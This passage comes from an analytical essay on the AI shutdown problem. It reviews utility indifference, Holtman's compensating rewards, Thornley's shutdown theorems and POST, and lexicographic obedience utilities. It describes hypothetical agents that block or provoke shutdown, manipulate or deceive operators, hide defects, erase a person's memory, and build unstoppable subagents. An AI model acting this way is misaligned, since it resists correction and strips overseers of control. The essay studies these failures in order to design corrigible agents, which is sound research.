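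A critic raised the deeper worry that if the AI's real conduct frightened people into wanting to stop it, the AI could lock the doors on the grounds that their desire had an ordinary cause and only the imagined, causeless kind counts. The reply was that locking the doors would lower the AI's score in the imagined world where somebody tries to get through them. The AI would have to tell that world from the real one by observation, and training would let its alarming behaviour play out before switching the person's wishes. This seems a fair answer if the imagined people behave enough like real ones. It also requires a model of the world with a separable part for "this person wants to press the button", and nobody has shown how to guarantee that in a learned model.

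### Looking for something in between

A useful class of utility functions would exclude the write-down-the-policy trick but still include functions that express deference. The functions in the most general class rank whole policies, including what an agent would do in situations that never arise. In a comment on Byrnes's post, tailcalled divides this class by calling a utility function consequentialist if it has the form *u*(π) = *v*(*d*(π)), where *d*(π) is the history that results from deploying policy π. Only the results of deployment matter to such a function. This definition excludes, for example, a useless function that rewards a high value for one particular connection in a neural network.

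The stop-button function falls between these extremes. It depends on two imagined deployments rather than one, and on nothing else about the policy. If the ordinary goal depends only on the final state and always scores between 0 and 1, jamming the office button never totals more than 1, and Work never totals less than 1. So no such goal makes jamming strictly better than working, although jamming could win if a broken robot were worth 100. Unlike the table of four policies, this class of functions rules out some bad behaviour, though the example covers only one small office.

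In a follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), tailcalled states the idea more broadly, as rewarding the AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens instead of for the outcome. Measuring this connection is a further problem.

Byrnes offers a less formal candidate, an AI that rates each plan on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then combines the ratings. The word "remain" matters a lot because it counts even a temporary loss of control against a plan. For example, a modest plan might score 0.6 on paperclips and 0.9 on control, while a plan to disempower people and restore them to power later might score 1 on paperclips and 0 on remaining in control. The averages are 0.75 and 0.5, so the modest plan wins. If the second concept were "the humans will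 ultimately wind up in control", the takeover might score 0.9 on it and win with an average of 0.95.

A critic wanted Byrnes's proposal written in mathematics. The critic also asked how much weight the AI could give to human control before it became useless, and whether strong optimisation would find plans that score well on both concepts while defeating their purpose. Byrnes answered that people plainly act on fuzzy concepts that extend over time, such as going to a football game, though nobody knows how to formalise them. He had no finished design and was rebutting the claim that this line of research is doomed. He later grew somewhat more sceptical of the approach. His example shows that a planner can care about future results and other things at once, but not that "the humans will remain in control" keeps its meaning when a very capable planner searches for high scores.

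### What does coherence mean here?

The commenter who objected to the final-state restriction also objected that VNM-incoherence isn't what Yudkowsky means by incoherence. The four VNM axioms constrain behaviour very little, whereas Yudkowsky seems to have in mind a kind of coherence that nearly always gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. TurnTrout's reading had some basis, since Yudkowsky describes coherent planning as having a "consistent utility function". But if any utility function over histories counted, Yudkowsky's claim would be trivially false, so he must be assuming something about what capable agents care about.

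Byrnes thinks the assumption is that agents care only about the future state of the world. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of a diner who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and ends up where he started. The diner is wasting money if he cares only about which pizza he gets, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. In a comment on the 2024 post *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, Byrnes suggests replacing talk of VNM agents with talk of agents that care about what will happen in the future. One critic of his reading of Yudkowsky thought that MIRI's researchers had meant preferences over whole worlds, including how they unfold.

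People also dispute whether capable agents must satisfy the axioms. The usual argument is that an agent that violates them will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, and that a capable agent won't do this. One philosopher argued that none of the theorems usually cited shows that violating the axioms leads to such choices. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about such losses. Dutch book arguments, which show that somebody with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that are certain to lose, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern losing strategies, but it assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive.

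The remaining argument relies on money pumps, and its weak point is completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a Fabergé egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but can't rank either against its lost wedding album. It may turn down the egg with the dollar for a later choice between the album and the egg alone, then take the egg and end up with a dollar less than it could have had. To prevent this, the philosopher proposes a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences.

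Yudkowsky replied that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he can swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump, and the agent won't object. The rule blocks that swap. He also compared such agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing, and asked for a concrete example of such an agent that steers the future. Another commenter observed that an agent following the rule may come to behave as if its preferences were complete once it has faced enough choices.

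The philosopher seems right about the theorems, which leaves room for agents with incomplete preferences. But Yudkowsky has another argument that doesn't rely on them. Training usually grades later outcomes, and an AI that loses resources by trading in circles will get worse grades than one that doesn't. This prediction about which agents training produces is plausible where grades depend only on results. Designers could also grade how an agent gets its results, and then the same pressure might favour deference. The main open question is how purely future systems will care about outcomes, which can't be determined from the axioms.

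### Turner's later verdict

In a note added in May 2023, TurnTrout judged his post practically irrelevant to alignment. He had come to think that it conflated utility with reward. A utility function describes what an agent prefers, while a reward function usually supplies the signal that adjusts a network's parameters during training. The network need not come to want reward or whatever the reward was meant to represent. He added that real policies aren't optimal, so a result about optimal policies may reveal little about real ones.

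Suppose training rewards a robot for ending at C, and C always lies to the right. The robot might learn to value C or just to go right. Whether it disables a correction depends on which it learned, and we can't determine that from the reward function alone.

These reasons don't affect the mathematics. If a system competently pursues fixed preferences over end states, the conflict over correction remains. The note undermines the inference from the reward that designers write to the preferences that a trained system has. This weakens the proposed ways around the proof just as much, because a designer can write a reward that penalizes "disable", or one that scores two imagined worlds, and still get a network that has learned something else.

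## Can an agent be made indifferent to its shutdown button?

The coffee robot behaved well only when the value of being switched off suited the particular office. A designer could have the agent work out that value, rather than fixing it in advance.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The guard doesn't make the AI safe, because the AI has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to what the guard does.

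### The compensating payment

Soares and colleagues turn this into a formula. Their agent takes a first action *a*, observes whether the programmers press the button, and then acts once more. It has a normal utility function *U*_N, which describes its task, and a shutdown utility function *U*_S, which rewards shutting down. Its overall utility is

*U* = *U*_N if nobody presses the button, and *U*_S + *f*(*a*) if somebody does,

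where *f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] − E[*U*_S | press, *a*].

E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] is the average normal utility after action *a*, counting only the cases in which nobody presses the button. The term *f* in the agent's utility function equals this average minus the utility the agent expects from shutting down.

Suppose the task is worth 10 units of utility and shutdown is worth 0, so the agent receives 10 extra units if it is shut down. The agent can work normally, or give up 1 unit to make a button press less likely or more likely.

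| Action | Chance of a press | Value if nobody presses | Expected utility without payment | Expected utility with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 1/2 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Obstruct the button | 1/10 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 9/10 | 9 | 0.9 | 9 |

The agent obstructs the button unless its utility function includes the correction term. The term makes the agent's expected utility independent of the chance of a press, so the agent won't use any resources to change that chance. It still shuts down when told to, because its first action has already fixed the term's value and only *U*_S affects what it does next.

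In the coffee robot's office, Work is now worth 1 and Jam is worth *q*, so Work beats Jam however reliable jamming is. But the formula can't assign Provoke a value, because provoking makes a press certain and leaves no cases without a press to average over. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, points out that the formula is undefined whenever the agent can predict a press with certainty.

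### Compensation for disasters

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could program the machines to stop when somebody presses the shutdown button. Suppose that doing so lowers utility by 0.1, and that shutdown has a utility of −1,000 if the machines keep running after the button is pressed.

- If the machines can stop, the task is worth 9.9 and shutdown is worth 0. The payment is 9.9, so the agent expects 9.9 either way.
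- If they can't, the task is worth 10 and shutdown is worth −1,000. The payment is 1,010, so the agent expects 10 either way.

The agent leaves the machines unstoppable to save 0.1. It would do the same if the disaster were a million times worse, because the compensation always makes up the loss. For the same reason, it won't sacrifice anything to repair a broken button or to make sure that its successors obey one. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on an AI alignment website, attributes this to the minus sign in front of *U*_S, which makes the compensation grow as the outcome of shutdown gets worse.

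This failure follows from one of the desiderata. Before the button is pressed, the agent is supposed to maximise *U*_N, and an agent that cares only about *U*_N has no reason to give up 0.1 to stop the machines. Soares and colleagues therefore ask how much an agent *should* give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. It shouldn't be willing to give up everything, since it might then use up its resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

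### Pressing the button on bad news

The payment also makes the agent choose its first action as if the button will never be pressed. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10.

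The arm moves the bad outcomes into the cases where the agent gets compensation, without affecting the coin. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets what it regards as bad news, so that people press the button. It might also try to stop people from shutting it down after good news.

Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might fix this problem, but that the building-site problem would be harder.

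### Intervening on the button

Jessica Taylor's *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) describes a version that uses counterfactual reasoning. The version depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and intervening to bring it about. Conditioning on "no press" means considering only the cases in which nobody pressed the button. If the agent has built its arm, the coin landed heads in all of those cases. Intervening means considering every case, whether the coin landed heads or tails, and imagining that something prevents the button from being pressed in each.

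Taylor imagines a hidden three-sided die. Very occasionally it triggers a mechanism that stops the button from going down, and equally rarely one that pushes it down. The rest of the time it does nothing. The agent cares only about the rare cases, in which pushing or guarding the button makes no difference. In effect, it maximises

*w* E[*U*_N | do(no press)] + (1 − *w*) E[*U*_S | do(press)],

where "do" marks an intervention and *w* is a fixed weight between 0 and 1.

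This makes two changes to the original formula, each fixing a different failure. Fixed weights replace the compensation term, so nothing offsets the loss from a disastrous shutdown. With *w* = ½, stoppable machines are worth 4.95 and unstoppable ones −495, so the agent gives up the 0.1. Carey and Everitt consider this the method's main improvement, because the agent prepares for shutdown and avoids creating subagents that ignore it.

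Fixed weights alone don't remove the incentive to build the arm. Arbital describes an AI that conditions on whether the button is pressed and gives the two cases weights of ¾ and ¼. If an asteroid is approaching, the AI resolves to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the AI evaluates this plan as if it had made a collision less likely. An AI that intervenes on the button instead of conditioning on it avoids this error. When the button is held unpressed, the coin still lands tails half the time, so the AI gains nothing by building the arm.

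The weights are arbitrary. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor and Chris Olah tried setting them to the true probability of a press, given what the agent does. In one of their examples, an AI's options include making 10 paperclips and getting shut down for it, or shutting down immediately. The only stable solution is to choose between these two at random, so half the time the AI shuts down although nobody has asked it to. It treats the probability of a press as one half whatever it does, so each option scores 5.

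Taylor's own post is mainly about two problems that remain:

- The agent makes bad bets. In the cases it cares about, the button moves regardless of whether anyone pushes it. Suppose somebody sells a ticket for 1 that pays 10 if the supervisor pushes the button and it stays up, and she pushes it half the time. In the cases where the mechanism holds the button up, the ticket pays 5 on average, so the agent buys it. In reality, the button almost always works and the ticket almost never pays.
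- The agent plans for a button that fails. If people push a button and nothing happens, they will try to stop the AI in some other way, perhaps with bombs. The agent therefore has a reason to manipulate them in advance so that they don't.

The second problem seems worse to me than the first would suggest, because people most need other ways to stop an AI when the button has failed.

Indifference also doesn't remove motives for manipulation that are unrelated to the button. In an example from Carey and Everitt, the AI gets more ordinary reward by manipulating its operator, who may then fail to ask for shutdown when shutdown would be better. Agents built on either form of indifference manipulate the operator and then obey whatever request comes. On average, this leaves the operator worse off than if the AI had been off.

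### Holtman's car factory

Holtman returns to the compensating payment, but calculates it differently and proves a positive result. In his example, an agent runs a car factory and receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, people will press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. At each step, the agent can make ten cars, or make nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

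Without a correction, the agent lobbies for the button to be pressed later. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying. At 1.5, the agent still lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one.

Holtman instead has the agent calculate a one-off payment when the press comes:

payment = *V*_N − *V*_S.

Here *V*_N is the most the agent could expect to earn from then on under the normal reward, and *V*_S is the most it could expect under the new one. With five steps left, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, petrol cars would have earned 100 and electric cars will earn 50, so the payment is 50. With this payment, the agent loses a car by lobbying and gains nothing. In the simulations, it stops lobbying no matter how effective lobbying is.

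After the press, the agent acts like one that has only the new reward, because the compensating reward no longer depends on anything it does. At the moment of the press, the agent's expected value is *V*_S + (*V*_N − *V*_S) = *V*_N, the same as if the button had not been pressed. By backward induction, a future press never changes the value of an earlier action, so until the press the agent acts exactly like one with only the normal reward.

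Because the compensation is calculated from the agent's actual situation, it also removes the illusion about the coin. In Holtman's version, the agent can give up ten cars for a gamble that yields twenty or none, and can build an arm that presses the button if the gamble loses. Agents based on the 2015 formula take this gamble even with a 30% chance of winning, while Holtman's agent takes it only if the chance is at least 50%. When Holtman's agent does gamble, it still builds the arm, because doing so uses no resources in this simulation.

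The compensating reward alone doesn't solve the building-site problem. If something is going to disable electric car production, the agent won't give up even one petrol car to prevent it. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever *V*_S falls below a chosen threshold. The agent then protects its ability to make electric cars, and if it builds a second assembly line, it builds one that it can stop. The penalty determines how much the agent should give up to preserve shutdown, but the agent no longer maximises its normal reward alone before the button is pressed.

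The first version of the proof makes three assumptions:

1. The agent can always act optimally without changing its reward function, and nothing else changes it.
2. The amount of reward doesn't depend on which reward function the agent has.
3. The rest of the world doesn't respond to which reward function the agent has.

If the third assumption fails, the agent can again exploit the minus sign by building a device that wrecks electric car production if it detects an agent with only the new reward. No such agent exists, so the device never goes off, but it lowers the calculated *V*_S and raises the compensating reward. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and gives an improved formula that needs neither the second assumption nor the third.

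The first assumption is harder to remove. In one simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent petrol cars if it deletes the payment from its reward function. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With a large penalty for changing the reward function, the agent holds out for about 5,000 cars, but Holtman notes that such a penalty also makes it easier to blackmail.

Holtman says that the agent meets all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues, but the proof of exact equivalence covers only two of them, shutting down after a press and pursuing the normal goal before one. Whether the agent leaves the button alone depends on engineering. The agent doesn't tamper with the button if tampering would reduce car production by 1%, is indifferent if production would stay the same, and presses or disables the button if doing so would increase production by 1%. *Incorrigibility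 in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises a similar worry that, under a simpler form of indifference, an AI might find a use for the button's parts.

The ban on unstoppable subagents is also incomplete. The new reward counts only finished cars, so the penalty doesn't cover a subagent that makes petrol engines. Holtman expects capable agents to want control over their subagents anyway, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

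Still, this is a counterexample to the strongest form of Yudkowsky's claim. In a wide range of environments, an agent can plan competently, accept shutdown and have no incentive to spend resources on influencing the button.

### The same payment in Turner's environment

A commenter proposed adding a compensating reward to TurnTrout's coloured letters, the same one that Holtman uses. Suppose an uncorrected agent can get at most 5, and people want to give it a new reward function under which it can get 3. When they correct it, it receives an extra 2, for a total of 5. As before, low rewards on the red endings keep the agent from disabling correction.

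The compensating reward adjusts to circumstances, which the fixed rewards couldn't do. If a slippery floor lowers the agent's expected value to 4.7, the compensating reward falls to 1.7. If a door opens to a location worth 6, it rises to 3. TurnTrout's proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when each ending has the same value whatever the dynamics.

But talking the supervisor out of a correction is also worth 5, and so is provoking one. The commenter conceded the point with an example. Suppose a person is going to decide to correct the agent anyway, but the agent could manipulate them into it one step earlier and then erase their memory of the manipulation. The results are identical, so an agent that looks only at results has no reason to prefer honesty, and manipulation is still weakly optimal, as TurnTrout said. The agent will choose whichever takes less effort, which may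 be manipulation, because explaining things properly is slow.

### Indifference and sensible bets

The bad bets that Taylor found aren't peculiar to her formula. A forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, shows that any agent with a certain kind of indifference must sometimes bet badly or have circular preferences. Let *P* be the event that the agent should be indifferent to, and *U* its ordinary utility function. The proof uses two conditions:

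- **Weak indifference.** If action A has higher expected *U* than action B given that *P* happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers A. This stops it from giving up utility in both cases just to change the chance of *P*.
- **Sane pure bets.** If A and B make *P* equally likely and A has higher expected *U*, the agent prefers A.

In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

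| Courier goes to | Bet on | *U* if Northland wins | *U* if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Call the four actions NN, NS, SS and SN, in the order of the rows.

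1. NN and NS make a Northland victory equally likely, and NS has higher expected *U*. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers NS to NN.
2. SS does better than NS whoever wins, because it avoids the fee. By weak indifference, the agent prefers SS to NS.
3. SS and SN make a Northland victory equally likely, and SN has higher expected *U*. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers SN to SS.
4. NN does better than SN whoever wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers NN to SN.

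So the agent prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN, which makes its preferences circular. The post argues that a similar problem exists for any utility function that doesn't value all outcomes equally.

The agent that Soares and colleagues describe satisfies weak indifference, so it can't also satisfy the condition called "sane pure bets". It will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the shutdown button and destroys a million paperclips if somebody does, even when a press is almost certain and the bet can't affect whether the button is pressed.

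One commenter would drop the "sane pure bets" condition, because it depends only on how likely the button is to be pressed and not on why. Suppose an AI wants to increase human intelligence. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that makes people cleverer but also makes them love the AI too much to switch it off. If the button is equally unlikely to be pressed either way and the virus works faster, the condition requires the AI to choose the virus.

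This is a good objection to the condition as stated, but the proof also works with a narrower condition that covers only bets that leave the agent's influence on people unchanged. NN and NS send the same courier to the same country and differ only in what the letter says, so the narrower condition still produces the circle. A defender who takes this route must therefore accept an agent that makes some plainly bad bets about its own shutdown, and find a way to limit the damage.

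The alternative is to give up weak indifference, though giving up half of it is enough. Let a Northland victory stand for shutdown, and suppose the agent may sacrifice utility to make shutdown more likely but never to make it less likely. Then it no longer has to prefer NN to SN, and the other three preferences form an ordinary ranking with SN at the top. But an expected-utility maximiser can follow this rule in every environment only if it values shutdown at least as much as anything it could get by continuing. The coffee robot valued shutdown that much when *x* was 1 or more, and provoking its supervisor was then at least as good as working.

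*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) accepts an agent that seeks its own shutdown, and argues that its incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought. If such an AI learned to escape human control, it would switch itself off. This is a useful safeguard against escape, but until then the AI still has a reason to frighten the people who control the button into pressing it.

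A defender could also question the assumption that the agent must be able to rank all its options, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley does in his theorems on shutdown. The two conditions would still be incompatible, because each requires a definite preference in the cases it covers. The defender would have to replace weak indifference with a weaker condition that lets the agent have no preference between some actions that lead to shutdown with different probabilities.

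## Which assumptions about rational preference does the conflict need?

An agent that can't rank all its options violates completeness, one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Whether this avoids the conflict depends on which axioms produce it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about shutdown from assumptions weaker than expected-utility maximisation, then asks what designers would lose by giving up each assumption. He requires less than corrigibility does. The agent must shut down when its button is pressed, not interfere with the button and otherwise be competent, but it needn't repair the button or accept new goals.

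### Leave, Prevent or Cause

In what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, an agent has three actions. If it chooses Leave, people keep full control of the shutdown button, and the agent expects a press with probability *g*. Prevent lowers that probability to *f*, and Cause raises it to *h*. The agent shuts down immediately if the button is pressed and keeps running otherwise. The actions change only the chance of a press, so manipulating the button uses no resources and has no side effects.

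The first theorem uses six assumptions. A trajectory is Thornley's word for a whole history of states and actions.

- Menu-independence: whether the agent prefers X to Y doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Transitivity: this is the same as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
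- Better chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X (with Y otherwise) to a lower one.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states.
- Indifference to shifted probability: if the agent is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.

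Suppose *f* is 0.1, *g* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.9, and the agent prefers carrying on to shutting down.

1. By backward induction, the agent treats Leave as a 50% chance of carrying on and Prevent as a 90% chance.
2. Carrying on after Prevent differs from carrying on after Leave only in what the agent did to the button. By the two indifference assumptions, the agent finds them equally good. The same goes for shutting down.
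3. By better chances, the agent prefers a 90% chance of carrying on to a 50% chance.
4. By transitivity, it therefore prefers Prevent to Leave. Cause offers only a 10% chance of carrying on, so the agent prefers Prevent to that too.

An agent that prefers shutting down will choose Cause, by the same argument in reverse. The size of the effect doesn't matter. An agent that prefers to keep running would choose Prevent even if it lowered the chance of a press only from 50% to 49.9%.

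The proof uses neither completeness nor continuity, and only a weak condition related to independence. It also assumes that the agent does not care whether it has manipulated the button. TurnTrout's proof needed a similar premise, that utility does not depend on colour.

If the agent has no preference between carrying on and shutting down, it has no preference among the three actions either. It might choose Leave, but nothing stops it from choosing Prevent.

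### How often agents care, and what they will pay

Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will often care whether they shut down. If they seldom did, the first theorem would matter little. The second theorem says that if an agent's preferences are menu-independent, transitive and complete, and it has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything worse than X is also worse than Y. This follows because completeness means that an agent with no preference between X and Y must be exactly indifferent between them, and transitivity then requires it to rank them the same way against every other option.

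Suppose an agent can live a short or a long life, and discovers between 0 and 5 facts in it. Among lives of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. Each short life can tie with at most one long life, so at most 6 pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. Unlike TurnTrout's count, this one doesn't rely on treating reward functions as equally likely. But it counts pairs of possible lives, and an agent may rarely face some of those choices. It also doesn't show whether the agent will prefer the long life or the short one.

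So far manipulation has been free. The third theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes pay for it. Write ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ for a trajectory in which the agent achieves *i* now and *j* later. Suppose the agent is patient in the following sense:

- It prefers ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ to ⟨*i*, *j*⟩, so it would give up *e* now to gain *ke* later.
- It prefers ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ to ⟨*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*⟩, so it would refuse an extra *e* now that costs it *le* later.

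By completeness, at least one of ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ and ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩ is as good as the other. If ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ is at least as good, transitivity implies that the agent prefers ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ to ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩, so it would sacrifice *e* to avoid shutting down. If ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩ is at least as good, transitivity implies that the agent prefers it to ⟨*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*⟩, so it would sacrifice *e* to bring shutdown about. The theorem also assumes menu-independence and indifference between trajectories with the same achievements at every step and the same shutdown time.

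In Thornley's example, the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down immediately or after an idle step. It will then give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering 101. A more patient agent would give up more. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, so designers face a trade-off between making an agent useful and keeping it from resisting shutdown.

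### What dropping each assumption would cost

An agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of these assumptions. Backward induction and better chances are poor ones to give up. An agent that violates backward induction doesn't look even one step ahead, and one that violates better chances might prefer coffee to no coffee and yet not prefer a 90% chance of coffee to a 10% chance. A useful agent could perhaps violate transitivity or indifference to shifted probability, but Thornley doesn't see how that would keep it from interfering with the button.

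Utility indifference gives up menu-independence. It compensates the robot for whatever it would lose by being switched off, so being switched off is as good as one cup of coffee when the robot stands to lose one cup, and as good as ten when it stands to lose ten. Thornley thinks the approach shows some promise, but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

Designers could also make the agent impatient by rewarding early achievements more than late ones. But the more impatient the agent is, the less useful it is, and even a minimally patient agent will sometimes sacrifice something now to influence its shutdown button later. The approach works only if manipulating the button always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

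The most obvious candidate is indifference to attempted manipulation. If people could train an agent to dislike tampering with its button, the first theorem wouldn't apply. Thornley has two doubts about this:

- The aversion may be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, argue misleadingly, make threats, build a decoy button or recruit other agents to do the blocking. No simple formula covers all of these.
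- The aversion may be too weak. It might hold throughout training and then give way when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity.

These are reasonable doubts about training, but they don't show that corrigibility conflicts with rational preference. An agent with a broad, strong aversion to manipulation would satisfy all the other assumptions.

### Giving up completeness

The remaining assumption is completeness, which Thornley (2025) proposes to drop in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. The agent that couldn't rank a Fabergé egg against its wedding album had the kind of incomplete preferences he proposes. Adding a dollar to the egg didn't make the agent prefer it, as it would have if the agent had been indifferent between the two. Thornley calls this insensitivity a preferential gap.

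His condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before shutdown. "Preference" here describes behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random. The fact-finding agent could satisfy this condition by ranking short trajectories against each other and long trajectories against each other, while having no preference in any of the 36 pairs that contain one of each. The second theorem doesn't apply because the agent's preferences are incomplete, and the first doesn't apply because the agent doesn't prefer carrying on.

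Thornley argues that such an agent need not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because a competent agent never treats any length as impossible. Whatever it does, it gives at least a small probability to an early shutdown and to a late one. It is therefore choosing between two lotteries over the same lengths, and it can have a preference between those.

To get from POST to good behaviour, Thornley also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, someone who likes all the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. He proves that the agent will therefore compare two actions separately for each possible length, and reject an action that is worse for some lengths and better for none. He calls this neutrality.

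In his example, an agent cares only about paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it gives up one paperclip at the first step but will probably run for longer.

| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

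An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields more paperclips than resisting, whether shutdown comes early (1 against 0) or late (3 against 2). This works even though the agent's goal is bad. Thornley argues that the agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it.

But the example depends on resistance reducing the number of paperclips. If it didn't, the two actions would be equally good for each length, and neutrality wouldn't favour either. Worse, a neutral agent would hide a defect from its supervisor if doing so produced an extra paperclip at the first step, even if it also made her less likely to switch the agent off. Hiding the defect would then yield 2 paperclips if shutdown came early and 4 if it came late. Holtman's agent had the same weakness, since it left its button alone only when tampering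 reduced car production.

A commenter on Thornley's forum post *The shutdown problem* thought such cases would be common, because tricking people or hiding things from them often helps an agent with its task and avoids shutdown as a side effect. The commenter also objected that the agent has to plan for absurd situations, such as one in which it does something egregious and people still don't shut it down. Both objections seem right to me for agents with bad goals. POST removes only one motive for deceiving people, the wish to keep running.

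### When the person's preferences are incomplete

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also drops completeness, but for the human instead of the AI. It studies an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from her choices. As in the off-switch game, the robot can carry out a plan, do nothing or defer to the person, who can then approve the plan or switch the robot off.

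Suppose the robot is certain that its plan is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring to her is also worth 10. If she wrongly rejects the plan one time in ten, deferring is worth only 9, so the robot acts without her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is never the best option for a robot with no uncertainty when the person makes such errors. If the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal when the person makes no errors, but otherwise it depends on the robot's beliefs about the plan's worth and the person's error rate.

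Incomplete preferences matter because a robot can mistake them for error. Suppose a person can't rank a fast, bumpy journey against a slow, smooth one. If she has to choose one on a questionnaire, she may pick the fast one today and the slow one tomorrow. The robot takes this for unreliability, and if it is certain of her utility, it then has a reason to bypass her. If she can answer that she can't compare them, no other action is strictly better for the robot than deferring.

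This is a good argument for letting people say they can't choose, but "requires" in the title is too strong. An uncertain robot may still defer to someone it considers unreliable. And when the robot can't rank its own options on a person's behalf, the proof shows only that no option is better than deferring, so the robot might not defer.

Their treatment of shutdown asks for three things:

1. If the person tells the robot to shut down, it never blocks the shutdown.
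2. If she doesn't, it never causes one.
3. Preferences about the task don't depend on preferences about shutdown, or the other way round.

The third condition requires utility to be the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the first two conditions can then hold for every task only if the shutdown term depends on the person's instruction. For example, the shutdown term could give the robot a bonus for doing as she says, whether she tells it to stop or to carry on.

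The bonus for obeying has to be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. With three such tasks, the bonus must be more than 30, and no finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus makes the robot useless. Infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7, so the robot can't tell good work from bad.

Their solution is a lexicographic utility, under which the robot compares its options first by obedience and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that some goods outrank any amount of others, and they violate the continuity axiom. Suppose the robot's options, from best to worst, are to obey and score 5 on the task, to obey and score 3, and to disobey and score 10. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and the worst to be exactly as good as the middle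 option. No gamble is, because any chance of disobedience makes it worse than the middle option, and without that chance it is simply the best option.

So a robot can put shutdown first and still care about its work, but its preferences will violate continuity unless there is a limit to what it can gain. In the earlier example with A, B and C, discounting kept the total reward below 10, so a penalty of 11 was enough to outweigh it.

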